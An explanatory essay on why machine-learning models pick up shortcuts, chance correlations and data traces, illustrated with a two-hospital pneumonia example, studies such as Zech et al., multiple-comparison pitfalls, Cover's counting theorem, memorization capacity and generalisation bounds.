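# Why statistical models learn unintended patterns, and how to engineer learned systems accordingly

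## When a learned pattern counts as unintended

A statistical model is a rule that turns an input into a prediction, and its details come from data rather than from a programmer. It might predict a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, or the next word from the first half of a sentence. The idea is older than computers. In 1693 the astronomer Edmund Halley used records of births and deaths from the city of Breslau to estimate how likely a person of any given age was to die within the year, and saw that he could use the estimates to price life annuities. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, conclude from this example that "prediction requires no physics". Halley could make his estimates without a theory of why people die at the ages they do, because past regularities often continue.

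This independence from theory makes models widely useful, but it also means they will learn whatever patterns help them fit the data, including coincidences, quirks of the place the data came from, and habits of the people who recorded it. An unintended pattern is one that a model has learned but that its designers did not want it to use. Whether a pattern is unintended depends partly on statistics and partly on what the designers wanted, which they have rarely written down.

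### Parameters, loss and training

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training can change. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) starts with a rule that predicts from a student's average homework grade whether the student will pass the final exam. Its one parameter is a threshold grade above which the rule predicts a pass. A rule that takes five homework grades needs a weight for each. Large modern models have billions of parameters.

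To set the parameters, the designer collects a training set: in this case, last year's students together with their exam results. The exam result is the label, the thing to predict, and any property of the input that helps to predict it is a cue. The designer also picks a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and its average over the training set is just the error rate:

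$$\hat{L}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $h$ is the rule, $x_i$ is one of the $n$ inputs, $y_i$ is its label and $\ell$ is the loss on that example. Training searches for parameter values that make this average small.

A small average error on the training set is weak evidence that a model will work on new cases, since the search picked the rule to fit those examples. Designers therefore keep some examples out of training and test the model on these held-out data. The result is a fair guide to new cases if they come from the same data source, meaning the same process that generated the examples (the same hospitals or websites, say). New cases often come from a different source. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) defines distribution shift as a difference between the training distribution and the test distribution. It can arise when a model is used at a hospital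 that was absent from its training data, or at the same hospitals with a different mix of patients.

The formula contains only predictions and labels. A designer can penalise some mistakes more than others. For example, Seldin's fire alarm has a loss of 3,000,000 kroner for a missed fire and 2,000 for a needless call to the fire brigade. But this loss still only compares outputs with labels. It has no term for how the model reached its output or for what the designer intended. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about features, which it defines as any function of the input. When training minimises an ordinary classification loss, it distinguishes between features only by how well they predict the label, so it doesn't favour an animal's ears over a faint texture that predicts equally well.

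So the mathematics does not include the developer's intention. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes developers as working with a loose idea of a "true function" that they cannot fully specify, while infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly. Developers have only limited control over which of those functions the search finds.

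### Two hospitals

Suppose a team collects 10,000 chest X-rays, 5,000 from each of two hospitals, to train a model that detects pneumonia. At hospital A 90% of the patients have pneumonia, and at hospital B 10% do. The hospitals use different scanners, and each scanner leaves a mark on the image that shows which hospital it came from.

One simple rule, the hospital rule, uses only the mark and predicts pneumonia for every scan from A and no scan from B. Another, the lung rule, uses only the lungs and is right 85% of the time at any hospital, for ill and healthy patients alike.

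| Group | X-rays | Hospital rule right | Lung rule right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, pneumonia | 4,500 | 4,500 | 3,825 |
| A, no pneumonia | 500 | 0 | 425 |
| B, pneumonia | 500 | 0 | 425 |
| B, no pneumonia | 4,500 | 4,500 | 3,825 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,000 | 8,500 |

The hospital rule has an average loss of 0.10 and the lung rule 0.15. A training procedure that had to choose between them would choose the hospital rule, and it would be doing exactly what the team set it up to do. (A model free to combine the two cues would still side with the hospital whenever they conflict, because the hospital is the stronger evidence.)

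Each row of the table is a group, which *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) defines by the class label and the unwanted cue together. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy in the group it handles worst, which is 0% for the hospital rule and 85% for the lung rule. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives formulas for both the loss averaged over all groups and the maximum of the groups' losses, and notes that models trained on the average have high worst-group errors. The lung rule has the lower maximum loss, 0.15 compared with 1.00 for the hospital rule. But computing that maximum requires someone to first suspect the scanner mark and record the hospital for each scan, information that the ordinary loss does not use.

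The hospital rule would also be right on about 90% of held-out scans from A and B, so testing on them would not expose the problem. Then the team installs the model at a third hospital that uses A's scanner and where 10% of patients have pneumonia. The hospital rule predicts pneumonia for everyone there and is right 10% of the time, while the lung rule is still right 85% of the time.

The numbers above are invented, but the same situation has occurred in practice. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained image networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of scans were labeled as pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly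 chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861. The network trained on both sites reached 0.931 on new scans pooled from the two, but 0.815 on scans from a third site in Indiana. Perhaps the most informative results are those for each training hospital separately, 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Knowing the hospital doesn't help rank patients within it, and the network's margin over guessing was about 29% smaller at Mount Sinai and 46% smaller at NIH than on the pooled scans.

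Zech and colleagues also tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible. They drew samples of 10,000 patients from each site and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the sites. When 5% of patients at each site had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on new scans from the training hospitals and 0.732 on scans from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 at the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so the scores there are imprecise, but a gap that wide is much larger than chance would produce in a sample that small.

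### Chance patterns, shortcuts and data traces

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies learned rules by how well they perform on new test examples from the same source as the training data and on test examples from a systematically different source.

A chance pattern disappears in fresh data from the same source. Among the 10,000 patients, those whose record number ends in 7 may happen to have pneumonia a little more often, and a flexible enough model can use that if the number is visible on the film. The link is gone among the next 10,000 patients. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after giving each candidate one trial shot. If enough poor archers try out, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen.

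A shortcut works on new data from the same source and fails when the source changes. In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned location. Using shape or counting white pixels (the moons were smaller) would have worked as well on the original layout, so no test on pictures from that source could have told the three rules apart. The same thing happens with real images. The models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* performed well on held-out X-rays from their own source but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays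 from another.

A model need not overfit, or fit its training set too closely, to learn an unintended pattern. Zech and colleagues reject overfitting as the explanation for their result because they computed every score on held-out scans. More scans from the same two hospitals would have eliminated a chance pattern but left the hospital cue just as predictive.

Data traces are regularities left by whoever or whatever produced the data. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three collections of language questions written by paid crowdworkers. Adding the writer's identity to a model's input raised its accuracy on all three, in one case from 52.2% to 56.4%, though on another the gain was small enough to be luck. A model could also often identify the most prolific writers from their text alone. On questions by writers absent from the training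 set, accuracy fell by up to 23 points. To test whether those writers simply asked harder questions, the researchers kept a single prolific writer's questions out of training, then moved a small share of them into the training set, and repeated this for other prolific writers. On two of the collections accuracy then rose by 10 to 20 points, which would not happen if the questions were merely hard. On the third, which had 380 writers and some 400,000 examples, the change was marginal.

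A trace, like a shortcut, survives fresh data, but a different change breaks it. The trace would remain if the same crowdworkers wrote new questions on new topics, but would disappear if new crowdworkers wrote questions on the old topics. The data's producer may also be a machine. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes subliminal learning, in which a language model sometimes picks up another model's strong preference for cats by training on number sequences the other model wrote.

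| Pattern | Fresh data, same source | Changed source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance pattern | Disappears | Disappears |
| Shortcut | Holds | Breaks |
| Data trace | Holds | Breaks if the producer of the data changes |
| Intended pattern | Holds | Holds |

In real cases, a cue can reflect both the patients and how their scans were labelled. The hospital cue did, because part of the difference between Mount Sinai and NIH came from labelling. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai scans counted a case as positive when the radiologist's report raised pneumonia as a possibility.

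The table also misses some unwanted patterns, which pass both tests. Patients too unstable to go to the radiology department get their X-ray from a portable scanner at the bedside. A model could learn that portable scans show pneumonia more often, and this cue might work well at new sites because hospitals in many places use portable scanners this way. Zech and colleagues point out that such a model may generalise and still be of little clinical use. The doctor who ordered the portable scan already knows that the patient is very ill.

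### What "spurious" means

Much of the literature calls unintended patterns spurious correlations, and the word "spurious" causes confusion. In statistics, a correlation between two variables is spurious if it comes from coincidence or from a third variable that drives both, rather than from one causing the other. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) similarly counts a correlation as spurious when it vanishes once the analyst holds a third variable constant.

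Non-causal correlations can still be good for prediction. Bell and Wang's example is the link between the tides and the brightness of the night. Both follow the phase of the moon and neither causes the other, but the link is stable, so someone could forecast one from the other. Seldin observes that boxers rarely wear glasses. Taking up boxing doesn't improve eyesight, but knowing that a person boxes is decent evidence that they see well.

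Most machine-learning researchers seem not to use the causal sense. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found 12 that did. The rest used one or more looser standards. In 44% of the papers, the objection was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data; in 36%, that it is irrelevant to the task; in 28%, that it causes harm; and in 18%, that the model uses a cue a person would not use.

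These standards can conflict over the same cue. Abusive comments online mention minority groups disproportionately often, so the correlation between such mentions and abuse is stable, but a moderation model that relies on it will flag harmless posts by and about those groups. It is odd to require human-likeness of a diagnostic system that its developers hope will outperform doctors. The generalisation standard requires a list of the places a model should generalise to, which papers seldom give, and no correlation holds under every conceivable change of source. Even the causal standard is hard to apply to the portable scanner, because the illness is part of the reason for the scan, which makes the link partly causal.

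Formal definitions don't settle the matter. *UNMASK* (2026) defines a spurious correlation as any pairing of a label $y$ with an attribute $a$ for which

$$P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y)$$

in the training data. Read literally, this covers every informative cue, cloudy lungs included. The definition makes sense as a way of listing candidates, but someone must then decide which of them are a problem. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model of language. A word can correlate with a label even though changing the word would leave the label as it was, and the correlation can be absent even though changing the word would alter the label. Since nearly every input feature correlates with the label to some degree, he argues, it takes knowledge of the domain to pick out the correlations that threaten a system's reliability.

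Zech's pneumonia network fails all four of the looser standards, but the standard a team chooses affects how it repairs the network. In the same study, a network that identified the hospital responded strongly to a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. A team that objects to the token because it is irrelevant might crop it out and stop there. A team that cares about generalisation would test the cropped version at another hospital. It would probably find the shortcut still there, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH scan were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

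## Patterns that arise by chance, and how to test for them

The hospital cue is a real pattern in scans from Mount Sinai and NIH, whereas the link between pneumonia and record numbers ending in 7 arose by chance. It makes sense to rule out chance patterns first, since good tests exist and most take little effort. People still misapply these tests, usually because they underestimate how many patterns they have searched through.

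### Why large datasets always contain patterns

Suppose a party has six guests, and any two of them either have met before or are strangers. Then there must be three guests who have all met each other, or three who are all strangers. To see why, pick one guest, Anna. Of the other five, she has either met at least three or not met at least three. Say she has met Ben, Carla and Dev. If any two of those three have met, they and Anna make a trio of acquaintances. If no two have, then Ben, Carla and Dev are a trio of strangers. If Anna has instead not met three of the guests, the same argument works with the words swapped. (Five guests are too few. If they sit at a round table and each knows only the two neighbours, there is no such trio.)

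*The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (Calude and Longo, 2016) uses the party to introduce a theorem by the British mathematician Frank Ramsey. For any group size $b$, subset size $n$ and number of colours $c$, Ramsey proved that if every $n$-item subset of a large enough collection is given one of the $c$ colours, the collection must contain $b$ items whose $n$-item subsets all have the same colour. At the party, $b$ is 3, $n$ is 2, and the two colours are "met" and "strangers". Van der Waerden's theorem is a similar result about sequences. If nine patients are recorded in order of arrival, with 1 for pneumonia and 0 for no pneumonia, some three equally spaced patients must share a diagnosis. This is true of all 512 possible sequences of nine, but not of every sequence of eight, since 01100110 has no such trio.

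Neither theorem depends on where the data came from, so both apply even to coin tosses. Enough coin tosses will contain regularities, so finding a regularity in a large database isn't in itself evidence of anything. This argument works against the view Calude and Longo were responding to, which Chris Anderson of *Wired* magazine put forward in a 2008 essay: "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves".

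They also make the stronger claim that the overwhelming majority of correlations in large databases are spurious. They define a correlation as spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and a string of data as random if no program shorter than the string can produce it. They base the claim on the fact that nearly all long strings are random in this sense. There are too few short programs to produce most long strings, so programs can shorten less than a fraction $2^{-m}$ of all strings by more than $m$ bits.

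This doesn't follow, because the count gives every possible database equal weight, and hospitals don't produce all databases with equal probability. Calude and Longo cite a benchmark in which the best compression software reduced files to about 86.4% of their size on average, and calculate that a random string of 2,048 bits would shrink that much with a probability below $10^{-82}$. Real files often shrink that much, so they must come from the tiny minority of strings that have structure. The definition is also too broad. Every finite pattern turns up in some random database, including the link between cloudy lungs and pneumonia, so a pattern that chance could have produced may still have another cause.

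A pattern can exist in the data without a machine learning model using it. Suppose someone sorts all pairs among 10,000 patients into two kinds. The standard bound for Ramsey's theorem guarantees a group of eight patients whose pairs are all of the same kind. A rule that improved predictions for only those eight would lower the average loss by at most 0.0008. In the two-hospital example, using the scanner mark lowers the average loss from 0.50, the loss from guessing, to 0.10. The guaranteed patterns are mostly too small to affect a procedure that minimises average loss. A chance pattern becomes a problem when the search covers so many candidates that some fit much of the sample.

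### Searching through many variables

Calude and Longo write that more data will contain more meaningless correlations. In medical data, for example, it matters a lot whether "more data" means more patients or more facts about each patient.

Suppose an analyst has 100 patients and 1,000 variables for each, all of them random noise. She tests every variable against the diagnosis and keeps those that pass at the 5% level, which a noise variable does 5% of the time. With 100 patients, passing takes a correlation of about 0.20 in either direction. About 50 of the 1,000 variables will pass, and the largest correlation will be roughly 0.34. A single noise variable would reach 0.34 only about once in 2,000 tries, so the result would be convincing if she had tested only that variable. Because she tested 1,000, a correlation of about that size is unsurprising even when every variable is noise.

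The figure of 0.34 is an approximation. The correlation between two unrelated variables in $n$ cases varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.1 for 100 patients. The most extreme of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is usually about 3.4 standard deviations from the centre. With 10,000 patients, the standard deviation would fall to 0.01 and the largest correlation to about 0.034. About 50 variables would still pass the 5% test, because its threshold falls too, but they would all be too weak to help much with prediction. Adding patients therefore shrinks chance correlations, while adding variables creates more of them and raises the largest, so the risk is greatest in databases with many variables and few patients.

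### Freedman's paradox

After listing correlations, analysts usually put the promising variables into one model, which can make a chance result look even better. The statistician David Freedman showed this in 1983 with a table of random numbers, using one column as the outcome and the other 50 as possible predictors. With 50 noise variables and only 100 rows of data, a linear model will explain about half of the variation in the outcome, just because it has so many weights to adjust. Most analysts would distrust that model, but they might then drop the weak variables and refit it with the rest. The standard significance tests assume that the analyst chose the variables in advance. Here they were kept because they happened to fit this sample, so a model built from noise can look highly significant.

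*Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson, 2009) tested stepwise selection, which adds and removes variables one at a time according to their significance, on 10,000 simulated datasets, each with 40 cases and 20 noise variables. The 95% confidence intervals for the selected variables contained the true value, zero, only 41.9% of the time. The significance threshold for including a variable was a lenient 15%, the software's default. A 5% threshold would have reduced the 41.9% to 0%, because a variable could then enter the model only if its interval excluded zero.

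Selection also distorts real effects. In another simulation, one variable had a true effect of 0.05, which is hard to detect in 40 cases. Stepwise selection tended to pick it only when the sample exaggerated it, and the average estimate was 0.168. Lukacs and colleagues instead average over all the possible models, giving more weight to those that fit well for their number of parameters. For the 20 noise variables, this meant fitting 1,048,576 models to each dataset, and the intervals then contained the true value about 95% of the time. For the weak effect, averaging gave 0.031, which is too low but much closer. Nobody can enumerate all the possible models for a neural network, so designers need another way to judge how much a model can fit by chance.

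### How many labelings a linear rule can fit

For linear rules there is an exact answer. A linear rule multiplies each of $d$ measurements by a weight, adds up the results and predicts pneumonia if the total is positive. Suppose there are $N$ patients, and each is either ill or healthy. There are $2^N$ ways to assign those labels. The number that some linear rule can reproduce without a mistake is

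$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

provided that the patients are in general position, meaning that no $d$ or fewer of them have measurements that are linearly dependent. The information theorist Thomas Cover published this result in 1965, though Cover and Efron trace the underlying theorem to the geometer Jakob Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Start with $N$ patients and add one more. Each labeling that a linear rule could fit before still works with at least one label for the new patient. It works with both labels if some boundary that separates the old patients passes exactly through the new one, since a tiny nudge then puts the new patient on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are $C(N,d-1)$ labelings of this kind.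 Therefore

$$C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1)$$

This is the rule for building Pascal's triangle. Starting from $C(1,d)=2$, because a single patient can have either label, it produces the formula.

When there are twice as many patients as measurements, $N = 2d$, and the sum covers the first $d$ of the $2d$ entries in a row of Pascal's triangle. The row is symmetric and adds up to $2^{2d-1}$, so its first half adds up to $2^{2d-2}$. Doubling that gives $2^{2d-1}$, exactly half of the $2^{2d}$ possible labelings. With 100 patients and 50 meaningless measurements, there is a 50% chance that some linear rule will classify random diagnoses perfectly.

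If there are at least as many measurements as patients, the formula gives $2^N$, so a linear rule can fit any labels. The analyst with 1,000 noise variables was in this position. But with 200 patients and 50 measurements, a linear rule can fit fewer than one labeling in a trillion, so a perfect fit would be very strong evidence of a real relationship. Cover also concluded that unless the training examples outnumber the capacity of the set of rules (here, $2d$), several rules will probably fit all the training data but disagree about the next patient.

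### What networks can memorise

Neural networks can fit far more labelings than linear rules can. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that image networks which did well on ordinary photographs could also fit photographs with random labels. Wilson (2025) recounts in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that Zhang's group presented this as a contradiction of existing theory. Some standard theoretical tools use the amount of noise a model can fit to predict how well it will generalise. By that measure these networks should have failed on new photographs, but they did not.

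In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity in small language models. They trained the models on strings of 64 random tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so every string contained 704 bits of information and no general pattern to learn. They then calculated how many fewer bits were needed to describe the training strings when the trained model was available. Any saving had to come from memorization. The saving grew with the dataset until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 strings. Increasing the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, because training may not find the best way to store the data.

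Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with real text. The models memorised datasets small enough to fit within their capacity. As the dataset approached that capacity, predictions on unseen text got worse, and once it exceeded the capacity, predictions improved quickly. One explanation they offer is that a full model can save space only by sharing information between examples, which means learning general patterns.

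This does not seem to be the only route to generalisation. The pneumonia classifier's 10,000 diagnoses contain at most 10,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a figure from language models that is only a rough guide here, about 2,800 parameters could hold them all. Image networks have millions of parameters, yet Zech's networks did well on held-out scans from the same hospitals.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found a similar result in a setting where they could vary everything. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to do division modulo a prime number, using half of all possible problems for training and the other half for testing. Models on this task sometimes "grok": they fit the training problems completely, but only begin to solve the test problems much later. Models with well over the capacity needed to memorise the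 training set still generalised straight away, so grokking does not start as soon as a model is large enough to memorise.

Whether a model memorised first seemed to depend on speed. Song and Ye measured how many passes through the data each model needed to solve 99% of the test problems, and how many it needed to memorise the same amount of data with random labels. Smaller models generalised faster than they memorised. Larger models memorised faster, and only they went through a memorising phase first. Across ten primes, the model size at which the two times were equal had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which consistent grokking began, although it was typically about 48% larger.

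A shortage of capacity can push a model towards general patterns, but a model with spare capacity may learn them anyway if they are quicker to learn. It is unclear how far this extends, because the models were small, there were only ten primes, and division, unlike pneumonia, has an exact rule to discover. The capacity figure also depends on the setup; Song and Ye measured about 0.785 bits per parameter.

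### Why the ability to fit noise doesn't imply poor generalisation

Capacity describes all the rules that a model could represent. What matters for new patients is the one rule that training picks. A theorem that Wilson uses, the countable-hypothesis bound, makes this precise:

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat{R}(h)$ is the average loss of rule $h$ on $n$ independent training cases, and $R(h)$ is its expected loss on new cases from the same source. $\Delta$ is the range of the loss, which is 1 for an error rate. $P(h)$ is the weight someone assigns to rule $h$ before seeing the data, and the weights of all the rules sum to at most 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the inequality holds for every rule at once, including the one training produces.

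The proof uses the multiple-comparisons argument again. For a single rule chosen in advance, and a loss between 0 and 1, the chance that luck makes the training loss too low by at least $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With many rules, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most the sum of their individual bounds. To keep that sum below $\delta$, we give each rule a share $P(h)\delta$ of the allowed risk. Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2} = P(h)\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the square root in the formula, which is larger for rules with smaller weights $P(h)$.

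A natural choice is to give more weight to rules with short descriptions. If a rule takes $b$ bits to write down in a coding scheme fixed beforehand, let $P(h) = 2^{-b}$, so that $\ln(1/P(h))$ is $b \ln 2$. With 100,000 training cases, a 5% chance of failure and a loss between 0 and 1, the gap between training loss and expected loss is at most:

| Length of the rule | Bits per training case | Largest gap |
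| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 bits | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 100,000 bits | 1 | 0.59 |

A 1,000-bit rule that makes no mistakes in training will be wrong on at most about 6% of new cases. For a 100,000-bit rule that also makes no mistakes in training, the limit is 59%, which is worse than flipping a coin. The limit should be this weak, because 100,000 bits is enough to list the label of every training case. A rule that fits 100,000 random labels will almost always need about 100,000 bits.

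The size of the model doesn't appear in the formula. A network with a billion parameters can have a good guarantee if the rule it learns fits the data and compresses to a small file. Wilson gives the example of a polynomial with terms up to the 150th power and a penalty that increases with the power. The polynomial can fit pure noise exactly, but when the data lie near a straight line, it fits something close to a straight line, because the higher powers would add to the penalty without improving the fit. He calls a preference like this one for lower powers a soft inductive bias. He also reproduces a version of Zhang's experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using a much older kind of model called a Gaussian process. It fits every training label even after he alters some of them, and its accuracy on new photographs declines gradually as he alters more.

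Guarantees of this kind can be useful in practice. Wilson cites one for a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10, which limits its error on new photographs to 16.6% with at least 95% probability. The bound can't show that training will find a compressible rule. The evidence for that is mostly experimental. Larger networks often compress to smaller files after training than smaller networks do, and Wilson regards the reason as an open question. A rule with a poor guarantee may still do well on new cases, so a team has to test it.

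### Testing a result for luck

The first step is to count the comparisons, including every variable, subgroup, model type and setting that the team tried but did not report. Such counts grow quickly. There are about 19.4 trillion ways to choose up to 10 variables out of 100. The count will still miss choices that nobody wrote down, and choices the team would have made differently if the data had looked different, such as where to put a cutoff for age. For a neural network, training is itself a search over more rules than anyone could list.

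Shuffling the labels avoids the counting problem. The team leaves the scans as they are, reassigns the diagnoses to patients at random, and reruns the entire analysis. Any pattern it then finds is due to chance. If the real labels were also unrelated to the scans, their score would beat the scores from all of 99 shuffles with a probability of only 1 in 100. The analyst with 1,000 noise variables would repeatedly see a largest correlation of about 0.34 after shuffling, and would know without a formula that hers was typical of chance. For a large network, the comparison has to use scores on held-out data, because training accuracy may reach 100% with either real or shuffled labels.

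Each shuffle must repeat every step that used the labels. An analyst who picks 15 variables using the real diagnoses, then shuffles only for the final fit, recreates Freedman's paradox. Retraining a large model 99 times may take too much compute, and a handful of shuffles gives only a rough comparison. The bigger limitation is that the test addresses only a weak hypothesis, that the inputs contain no usable information about the labels. A network that uses the lungs but has also memorised some record numbers would easily outperform every network trained on shuffled labels.

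To judge individual variables, the team can correct the threshold, most simply by dividing it by the number of comparisons. For 1,000 variables, 5% becomes 0.005%, and with 100 patients a variable then needs a correlation of about 0.39 instead of 0.20 to pass. This keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5%, but a real cue with a true correlation of 0.30 would pass only about one time in seven. Looser corrections, which limit the share of false discoveries among the variables that pass, make more sense when the team plans to retest all those variables.

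The last step is to keep a test set that isn't used to make any choices. Suppose a team compares 100 models on the same 1,000 test scans, and the models are each right 85% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the best of them will score about 88% by luck. Real models tend to make similar mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller, but the winning score is still too high on average. The usual solution is to have two held-out sets, one for choosing between models and one to use once at the end. Screening variables on one half of the data and confirming them on the other also helps, but it doesn't remove every false one. Of the 50 noise variables that pass a 5% test the first time, two or three will pass again. The sets must also be properly separate. If one patient's scans are split between the training and test sets, a network that has memorised the patient will get credit for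 recognising pneumonia.

Shortcuts pass all of these tests. In the two-hospital example, the correlation between hospital and diagnosis is 0.8, while the largest correlation among 1,000 noise variables in a sample of that size would be about 0.034, so the hospital correlation would easily survive any correction for multiple comparisons. With shuffled labels, a network would be right on about half of the held-out scans, compared with 90% for the hospital rule on the real ones. An untouched test set from the same two hospitals wouldn't expose the rule. The rule also has a short description, so with enough scans the countable-hypothesis bound would give it a good guarantee, but only for new cases from the same source.

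The team could catch this pattern by shuffling diagnoses only among patients of the same hospital. Each hospital would keep its pneumonia rate, but the lungs would no longer carry information about which of its patients are labeled as ill. A network that relies on the hospital alone would do as well on these labels as on the real ones. But the team can run this test only if it already suspects the hospital and has a record of where each scan came from.

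## Why training relies on real cues the designer did not want

The hospital cue passes tests for chance correlation because, at these two hospitals, it is better evidence of pneumonia than the appearance of the lungs. That explains why the pneumonia classifier relies on it, but the strength of a cue can't be the only reason networks use it, because they also rely on weak cues when the data contain a perfect one.

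### When the shortcut is the right answer

The best possible prediction for a patient combines all the available evidence. The convenient scale for this is log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where 0 means even chances and positive numbers favour pneumonia. In the two-hospital example the lung rule is right 85% of the time in every group, so once the diagnosis is fixed, the state of the lungs says nothing about the hospital. Bayes' rule then turns into a sum:

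$$\log\frac{P(\text{ill}\mid h,l)}{P(\text{healthy}\mid h,l)} = \log\frac{P(\text{ill})}{P(\text{healthy})} + \log\frac{P(h\mid \text{ill})}{P(h\mid \text{healthy})} + \log\frac{P(l\mid \text{ill})}{P(l\mid \text{healthy})}$$

Here $h$ is the hospital and $l$ is the appearance of the lungs. Half of the 10,000 patients are ill, so the first term is 0. Hospital A has 90% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones, so a scan from A adds $\ln 9 = 2.20$. Cloudy lungs add $\ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73$. A scan from B subtracts 2.20, and clear lungs subtract 1.73.

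| Scan | Log-odds | Probability of pneumonia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, cloudy lungs | 3.93 | 98% |
| A, clear lungs | 0.46 | 61% |
| B, cloudy lungs | −0.46 | 39% |
| B, clear lungs | −3.93 | 2% |

The lungs change how confident the prediction should be, but never which diagnosis is more likely. The best predictor therefore gives the same verdicts as the hospital rule, with the same 90% accuracy overall and 0% in the two smaller groups. No algorithm that has only these two cues can do better on new patients from these hospitals. To outweigh the hospital, the lung rule would have to be right more than 90% of the time. (A real network gets a graded signal from the lungs, so a very obvious pneumonia could still override the hospital.)

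The estimate of 2.20 has a standard error of about 0.04 with 10,000 scans and about 0.004 with a million, so more scans from A and B only make the team more certain that the hospital is the stronger cue.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call reliance on such cues a structural failure, and mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs don't show, so the most accurate predictor on those photographs has to use the ink. But if the network's job is to make the first diagnosis, nobody will have drawn any ink yet. A better optimiser would only find the ink sooner, so the team has to change what it is optimising, for example by reweighting the groups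 of photographs until ink no longer predicts cancer.

### Predictive cues that people overlook

A cue can be good evidence even if hardly anyone would notice it. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to see, so that a network misclassifies it. Many researchers regarded these errors as glitches. Ilyas and colleagues argued that they come from networks using real patterns in the data. With labels of +1 and −1, they call a feature $f$ useful if

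$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \geq \rho$$

for some positive $\rho$, and robust if it still correlates with the label after an adversary has made the most damaging permitted change to each input. A feature that is useful but not robust is real evidence that a tiny change can reverse.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" showed that images contain useful cues that people don't notice. Each training image was altered until a trained network classified it as another class, chosen at random, and was then relabelled as that class. A picture labelled "cat" might therefore still look like a dog. A new network trained on these images was tested on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Its accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, the new labels followed a fixed scheme in which,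 for example, every dog became a cat, so the visible cues consistently pointed to the wrong class. The network still classified 43.7% of the test photographs correctly.

Several researchers proposed other explanations. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested that the alterations contain faint traces of ordinary robust cues, and attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy to them. Leakage may account for more than that, but this lower bound leaves much of the accuracy unexplained. Leakage also seems a poor explanation for the 43.7%, because any faint traces would have had to outweigh much stronger visible cues for the wrong class.

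Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a model on unaltered inputs that were all mislabelled, and it too generalised to correctly labelled examples. He regards the relabelling experiments as a special case of learning from a model's errors. If so, the new network in those experiments may have been partly copying the first one. Even then, the cues must be predictive, because a copy can classify real photographs only if the original's cues work on them.

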